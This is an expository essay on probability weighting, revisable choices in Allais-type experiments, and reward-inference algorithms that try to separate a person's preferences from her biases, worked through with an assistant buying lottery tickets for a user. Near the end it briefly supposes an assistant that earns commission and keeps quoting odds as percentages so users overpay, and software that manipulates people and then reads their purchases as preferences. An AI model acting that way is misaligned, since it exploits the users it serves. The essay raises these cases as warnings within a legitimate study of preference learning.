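None of these experiments tests whether people would stand by the extra weight they give to a small chance of winning. The 1% chance in the Allais paradox is a chance of missing a fortune that is otherwise certain. People who keep their Allais choices may therefore be defending a concern for certainty, which doesn't explain why anyone would overpay for a small chance of winning.

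In Nielsen and Rehbeck's questions about independence, the smallest chance of any prize was 8%, and it always came with much larger chances of other prizes. Benjamin and his co-authors used only chances of 25% and 50%, to make the choices easy to understand.

A test of long shots could start with a choice between $10 for sure and a 5% chance of $100. The experimenter would then add a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and leads to the original choice on tails, and show only the overall chances. The last two columns give what the options are worth to someone with the 1992 curve and linear utility:

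| Choice | Safer option | Long shot | Value of safer option | Value of long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coin | $10 for sure | 5% chance of $100 | $10 | $13 |
| With the coin | 50% chance of $100, otherwise $10 | 52.5% chance of $100 | $48 | $43 |

Independence requires the same choice in both rows, but this person would take the long shot in the first and the safer option in the second. If she saw the conflict and chose the safer option both times, the ticket would be worth no more than $10 to her, and an assistant should stop paying $13 for it. If she chose the long shot both times, that might mean she values the larger prize more than its dollar amount suggests. She might also keep both choices and explain that getting some chance matters more to her than improving a chance she already has. That would be good evidence that she endorses her weighting, especially if she corrected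 violations of dominance in the same session.

### Pressure and wording

People may revise their choices to please the experimenter. In a 1968 study, MacCrimmon discussed the principles of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour, and most of their choices ended up consistent with those principles. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives.

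To check whether students revised their choices just because they were asked to reconsider, Benjamin and his co-authors also asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. The students changed only 1.9% of these pairs, but made their choices consistent in 46% of the pairs that conflicted. Being asked to think again therefore had little effect. But for conflicting pairs, the screen also pointed out that the student had chosen differently, and she could have taken this as a hint. When the researchers asked for reasons, students said they had tried to do what the experimenters wanted in about 1% of the cases where they revised and 3% of those where they didn't. This counts against pressure as a major cause of the revisions, though people may not notice it or admit to it.

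Few of Nielsen and Rehbeck's students selected the reversed principles, so the students weren't accepting every rule on offer. Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that 48% of the students would rather have their revised choices about independence count for payment than receive an extra $1, which suggests that about half of them really wanted to reconsider.

The wording and presentation of a principle can strongly affect whether people accept it. Herweg and his co-authors changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because they suspected it made the principles look too attractive. They left out the reversed rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better by comparison, and called the principles "choice assistants". They also let people revisit all the relevant choices, whether or not there was a conflict. The share of people who selected a principle at the start then ranged from about 40% to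 over 80%. The researchers counted a violation as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the principle, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the principle. Roughly 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

These results depend on the design too, because Herweg and his co-authors chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one question, both lotteries had a 20% chance of €30, but one had a 42% chance of €9 and the other only 38%. But the better lottery paid nothing in one of the cases where the worse one paid €30. Someone who hates regret might choose the worse lottery to avoid missing out on that €30. The experiment didn't test the form of independence discussed here, so its 70% can't replace Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures. It does show that people defend more of their violations when they can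 see a reason for them.

### Is there a preference to recover?

Letting people revise their choices makes sense as a test if they have settled preferences that their mistakes conceal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that we can't assume this. They say that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for the existence of such an agent.

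Their main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to choose the food at the front. If one customer, Joe, had perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control but was otherwise unchanged, he might still be drawn to the cake when it is at the front. His choice wouldn't involve any faulty reasoning, so removing faults wouldn't reveal whether he really prefers cake. Likewise, someone who perfectly understands a 5% chance might pay $13 for a ticket when the prize catches her attention and $6 when it doesn't, and there may be no fact about which price is the true one.

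A person with Allais preferences can satisfy independence by taking the safer option in both pairs or the riskier option in both. As Infante and colleagues point out, expected utility theory also doesn't determine which is more rational.

Their objection is weak when people are wrong about the odds. They accept that a customer who pays too much for electricity because the tariffs are confusing has probably made a mistake, since we can rank the tariffs by price without asking her. We can likewise check a person's beliefs about a gamble against its actual odds. The objection applies once a person understands the odds and an assistant has to decide what the gamble is worth to her.

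Some of the Cornell students' answers support the critics. In 46% of their explanations for revising a choice, students said they had made a mistake, but in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second answer as a sign that students had come to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the procedure had created new ones. Across the two sessions, 68% of the original choices matched, compared with 72% of the revised ones. This suggests that students were moving towards stable preferences, but the rise is small, and the same questions could have pushed them in the same direction both times.

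Benjamin and his co-authors also cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who thinks economists can use the idea of a purified preference without believing that it exists in anyone's head. He treats it as an account of what matters most to a person, which she can accept or dispute. This view suits an assistant that can describe its user's preferences to her and ask whether it has them right.

Sugden has since defended a more modest aim, which he calls regularisation. People who plan a public health service need a consistent measure of how bad each illness is, and patients' survey answers don't provide one. The planners can get one by straightening the patients' weighting curve, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker did in 2001. They should say openly that they need consistency for their own purposes, and they needn't claim that the patients made errors or truly want the result. An assistant that buys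 gambles for one person has less need for consistency. If its developers straightened her curve, they would replace a preference that Buchak considers reasonable with a standard of their own.

The economist Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross answer the charge differently. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat preferences as patterns that an observer attributes to a person to make sense of what she does. On this view, economists can talk about her preferences without assuming a rational agent inside her. If rank-dependent utility describes her choices best, Harrison and Ross are prepared to judge her welfare by that theory rather than by expected utility theory. This allows for a considered taste for long shots, but a probability weighting curve fitted to her choices may also reflect her poor grasp of the odds.

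## Reward-inference algorithms

A reward-inference algorithm learns what people want by working backwards from their choices, so its designers must first write down how goals lead to choices. They therefore have to take a position earlier than economists, who can fit a person's curve first and argue afterwards about whether to respect it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that do this kind of inference, one in economics and one in machine learning. Both usually assume that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs, and both face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

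In practice, designers allow for some random error. A common formula for the chance that a person picks option A over option B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

where V is what an option is worth to her and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is zero, she chooses at random. The larger β is, the more rarely she makes costly mistakes. This is called noisy rationality, and for gambles V is normally expected utility.

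The buyer who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100 and $79 for a 95% chance doesn't fit this assumption. If the algorithm models the value of money as the amount raised to some power, her first price requires a power of about 1.47, which makes her risk-seeking, and her second requires about 0.22, which makes her very cautious. The algorithm would estimate a power between the two and treat the remaining differences as noise. But she would name the same prices if asked again, so more data wouldn't correct the estimate.

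Replacing expected utility with the inverse-S curve would make the model fit her choices, but the designers would still have to say whether the curve reflects her preferences or her mistakes.

### Why simplicity doesn't identify the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her biases. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An algorithm observes only her policy, π = p(R), which is what she does in every situation. Even if the algorithm knows the policy perfectly, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

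Such a planner is absurd, and scientists normally rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the complexity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found three absurd pairs that are about as short as any pair can be. Applied to the buyer, these are:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She names these prices mechanically |
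| Only to name the prices she names | Perfectly |
| Never to name the prices she names | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

Any pair that explains her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs are short because each is just that program plus a few lines. A sensible pair must also specify which of her habits are errors and how large each error is. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she has the opposite goals but plans as if she had the original ones.

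The proof covers any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible pairs are longer is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support partly with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, including Slovic and Tversky's experiments on the Allais paradox. Even if the conjecture is false, the pair with the opposite goals remains.

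The inverse-S curve is a harder case because its competing explanations are all sensible, whereas no designer would believe that the buyer wants the opposite of everything she does. If the curve is her attitude to risk, its formula appears once in the program, in the reward function. Rewards can attach to actions, so they can include the value to her of choosing a gamble. If she misperceives the odds, the same formula appears once, in the planner. The two programs are about equally long and predict the same price for every simple gamble. A mixture of caution and stronger misperception needs a second formula, so a preference for simplicity would count against that explanation even though her choices provide no evidence against it.

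Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as sensible planning. Observation alone can't supply these. They don't consider this hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win and think that her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. Both motives lead to the same call, but a program that computes the odds from the cards differs from one that reads Bob's manner. Records of which boxes people open before choosing a drug are similar evidence of how they decide.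 Such evidence still needs interpreting, because someone who reads Alice's program must know what its variables stand for.

### Writing the errors in

A few years before this result, researchers had begun to allow for people's likely errors in their algorithms. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They could have false beliefs about which places were open and be tempted by food close at hand. From their routes, the algorithm estimated their preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together, and gave a probability to each combination.

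In one example, a person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The algorithm assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, because temptation could explain her visits to the donut shop. A version that doesn't model temptation concludes that she prefers donuts. In another example, a person takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the donut shop, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

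Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such routes, and the explanations people gave resembled the algorithm's. This shows that people share the assumption that temptation is an error, but the diner may not, since she might say that she simply likes donuts.

An algorithm like this could represent a homeowner who wrongly believes she has a 7% chance of a claim. It couldn't represent probability insensitivity, because its simulated people use their beliefs correctly. Its designers would have to add the insensitivity, which would require deciding how much of the inverse-S curve to call an error.

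### Learning the errors from known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing the errors in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate a simulated person's planner and used it to work out her goals. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that she plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either she is close to optimal or her goals are known in some of the tasks.

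The tasks were mazes with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. In the version with known goals, the network learned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A robot that pursued the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. It earned 79.7% when the researchers trained the same network to assume noisy rationality and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect rationality.

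However, a neural network only approximates planning, and this cost more than learning the errors gained in many cases. Four of the simulated people are especially relevant here, because they misjudged the chance that a move would go as intended:

| Simulated person | Exact planner that ignores the error | Learned planner, some goals known |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the likeliest result is likelier than it is | 97.5% | 82.1% |
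| Thinks the likeliest result is less likely than it is | 98.9% | 86.7% |
| Thinks it likelier, and chooses noisily | 8.7% | 79.2% |
| Thinks it less likely, and chooses noisily | 92.1% | 91.2% |

When these people chose without noise, ignoring their misperception worked better than trying to learn it. Shah and colleagues suggest a reason specific to their mazes. A person who misjudges the odds usually still reaches the best square, and a robot that knows which square is best can go there and stay. Errors matter more with gambles, because a wrong estimate of the buyer's attitude to risk changes the estimated value of every ticket.

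The idea of known goals can be applied to several of the experiments on the inverse-S curve. An algorithm could learn a person's mistakes from deterministic mirrors, which have a known correct price, and remove them from her lottery prices, much as Banki and his co-authors did. This assumes that she plans the same way in both tasks, which Oprea and his critics disagree about. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

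### Errors as a source of information

A person's errors can make their goals easier to infer when the algorithm has a correct description of those errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several kinds of error and gave the algorithm the right description of each. For every kind except one, some degree of error made the person's goals easier to infer than if the person had been perfectly rational. The researchers had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. The exception was an error that changed how people valued gains and losses.

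One of the errors that helped most was distorting probabilities. Chan and colleagues raised each probability to a power n and rescaled the results to add up to one. When an action has two possible outcomes, as in their first set of simulations, this is Gonzalez and Wu's curve with γ = n and δ = 1. The best n they found was 0.1, which makes the curve almost flat and turns a 5% chance into about 43%.

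Suppose someone must choose between a 90% chance of tea and a 10% chance of coffee. If she weights the chances correctly, she takes the tea unless she likes coffee more than nine times as much, so we learn little about her taste from her choice. With n = 0.1, she is so insensitive to the odds that she takes the coffee if she likes it at least a quarter more than tea, which makes her choice a good guide to which drink she prefers.

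The benefit depends on knowing that the flat curve is an error. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. They point out that with real people, researchers would have to infer the true goals from behaviour or reports, and would not detect a wrong assumption about the errors.

They also found that an algorithm that wrongly assumes noisy rationality could do worse than one that ignores the behaviour and keeps its initial guess. Assuming the right type of error but the wrong size was often much better than assuming noisy rationality, but in the buyer's case the type is in doubt.

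### How much damage does a wrong model do?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so later researchers asked how much a slightly wrong one could distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the assumed model can produce an error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible, measured as a squared distance. But the example behind this result changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the algorithm's data, which is unlikely in practice.

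The other, more encouraging answer is that the squared error in the reward is, on average, at most 2/c times the difference between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it must not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple example that breaks this condition, but smaller differences in behaviour still tended to go with smaller errors in the reward, both in their simulations and with real people playing a game about landing a spacecraft.

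Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring distance by the numbers in the reward function. If all the numbers are small, two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure that tracks the rankings, they conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred goals.

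The inverse-S curve is a problem even if Hong and colleagues are right. They measure a model's error by comparing a person's behavior with what the model predicts for someone with the same goals. Suppose the buyer cares only about average payoffs and misperceives the odds. A model that assumes accurate perception predicts that someone with her goals would pay $5, so it is badly wrong. But an algorithm using that model would not detect the error, because it could fit her $13 perfectly by treating the inverse-S curve as her goal. A better model would improve the result, as the bound implies, but we can't tell which model is better from how well it fits her choices.

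### Prospect theory in recent algorithms

Some designers now build the curve into their algorithms. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that moves among pedestrians and learns from people's comparisons of its possible actions. If a user treats a 2% chance of a collision as if it were 7%, an algorithm that assumes she weighs probabilities accurately will conclude that she minds collisions three and a half times as much as she does. It will then overstate her concern when a collision is likely.

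Tung and colleagues used simulated users to compare an algorithm that estimates only a user's goals with one that also estimates her weighting curve. The algorithm with the curve chose much better actions for users who followed prospect theory, and the simpler algorithm did best for users who followed expected utility. This supports estimating the curve separately instead of letting it distort the estimate of what users care about.

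The paper doesn't show what the robot should do with the curve. It calls the weighting a bias but judges the algorithms against the action that the simulated user would have chosen with that weighting, so a robot that copied a misperception perfectly would get a perfect score.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, apply the curve to training language models. They describe it as a bias in how people perceive probability, and argue that training should reflect how likely people think a model's outputs are, rather than how likely they actually are. At each training step, their method leaves out some words according to how the words' probability has changed. They show that a common safeguard, which limits how far any one step can change the model, is a special case of this method.

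In a test of following instructions, models trained on freshly generated text had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on a fixed set of texts, and the new method closed the gap. This success is weak evidence about human perception, because Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as those of money prizes. The method also helped with mathematics problems that a program marked, where, as they note, human perception seems irrelevant. If the curve is a misperception, the method trains models to suit people's mistaken view of the models' outputs.

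*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) also uses prospect theory to simulate people and describes the probability-weighting curve as a matter of perception. None of these three papers addresses whether people would endorse their own weights.

### An example with two formats

An algorithm could try to separate attitude from misperception by varying how it presents the odds. In an invented example, $100 is worth a hundred times as much to a user as $1. She gives a 5% chance of $100 a weight of 0.13 when she reads it as a percentage, and 0.08 when she sees it in the clearest format available, perhaps a picture of 100 tickets that she can draw from.

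If her attitude is the same in both formats and the clear format removes all misperception, then r(0.05) = 0.08. The gamble is then worth $8 to her, which is more than the average payoff of $5 but less than her original $13. She likes long shots, but less than her response to percentages suggests.

The answer changes if either assumption fails, or if money doesn't have the value assumed:

| What is really happening | What the gamble is worth to her |
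|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | $8 |
| Even in the clear format she takes 5% for 8%, and she has no taste for long shots | $5 |
| Even in the clear format she takes 5% for 28%, and she is as cautious as Buchak's example | $0.25 |
| The clear format makes her take 5% for 4%, and she gives small chances twice their due weight | $10 |
| She understood the percentage, and the clear format merely put her off gambling | $13 |
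| Both assumptions hold, but the value of money grows as the amount to the power 0.88 | about $5.70 |

Her original prices left a range of possible values from 25 cents to $13, and the second format narrows that range only for someone who accepts the assumptions. Designers also need to judge how clear a format is without relying on the prices it produces. They might test how well people remember or compare odds in each format. If they choose the format in which people pay closest to the average payoff, they have assumed that long shots aren't worth more than that.

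### Keeping several explanations open

An assistant can give each explanation in the table a probability, as Evans and colleagues did, instead of choosing one. It can then ask questions whose answers would differ depending on which explanation is right.

Suppose it starts with three explanations of the $13 price and considers them equally likely. More questions about percentages would be useless, because all three predict the same answers. So it offers her the gamble in the clear format, first for $10 and then for $6.50. She declines at $10 and accepts at $6.50. If people answer against their true valuation one time in ten, the probabilities change as follows:

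| Explanation | Value of the gamble | At the start | After she declines at $10 | After she accepts at $6.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude alone | $13 | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Misperception alone | $5 | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Some of each | $8 | 33% | 47% | 82% |

This calculation leaves out the possibility that the clear format put her off gambling. That explanation predicts the same answers as "some of each", so the assistant can't change the relative probability of the two explanations by repeating these questions. The ratio stays where the designers first set it. This is how Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies in practice, and the starting ratio is an example of what they call a normative assumption.

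The assistant could show her both prices a day later, when any tedium has worn off, and ask which one it should use. If she picks $8, that counts against the idea that the format only changed her mood. Her answer would also be some evidence of what she endorses. A price given in a clear format isn't evidence of that, because a person can understand the odds without having thought about how much risk she wants.

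### Correcting and deferring

While it remains unsure, the assistant has to decide which tickets to buy. Suppose the gamble is worth either $13 or $5 to her. If it declines a $10 ticket and she endorsed her price, she loses $3 of value. If it buys the ticket and she misperceived the odds, she loses $5. At any price t between $5 and $13, buying is better on average if the probability that she endorses her price is above

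(t − 5)/8

This is 12.5% for a $6 ticket and 62.5% for a $10 ticket. An assistant that is fairly sure she is mistaken should therefore still buy cheap tickets. With the final probabilities in the table above, the gamble is worth about $8.20 on average, so the assistant should pay no more than that.

Asking her may be better than either. If the two values are equally likely and a ticket costs $9, buying and declining both gain nothing on average. An answer that settled which value is correct would be worth $2, since half the time it would lead to a purchase worth $4 more than its price. It would also help with every later ticket, which makes a few minutes of her time easier to justify.

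These sums leave out other differences between wrongly overruling her and wrongly deferring to her. People may resent being overruled about their own money, and if that resentment costs her another $2, the threshold for the $10 ticket falls from 62.5% to 50%. On the other hand, she is unlikely to discover a wrong deferral, because 95% of the tickets lose whether or not they were worth buying, while she can notice a wrong correction if the assistant tells her which tickets it turned down. Herold and Netzer also warn that correcting her view of the odds could make her choices worse if it leaves an opposing bias about money in place.

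Armstrong and Mindermann also warn about assistants that can influence the people they learn from. Their example is software that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. An assistant that earned a commission on tickets could do the same by always quoting percentages. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those goals badly.

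By that definition, an assistant also overrides her if it could correct her misperception but doesn't. Taken literally, the definition would favour an assistant that took every decision away from a person who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination. A buyer might prefer to see the picture of 100 tickets and set her own limit, even if she sometimes gets it wrong.
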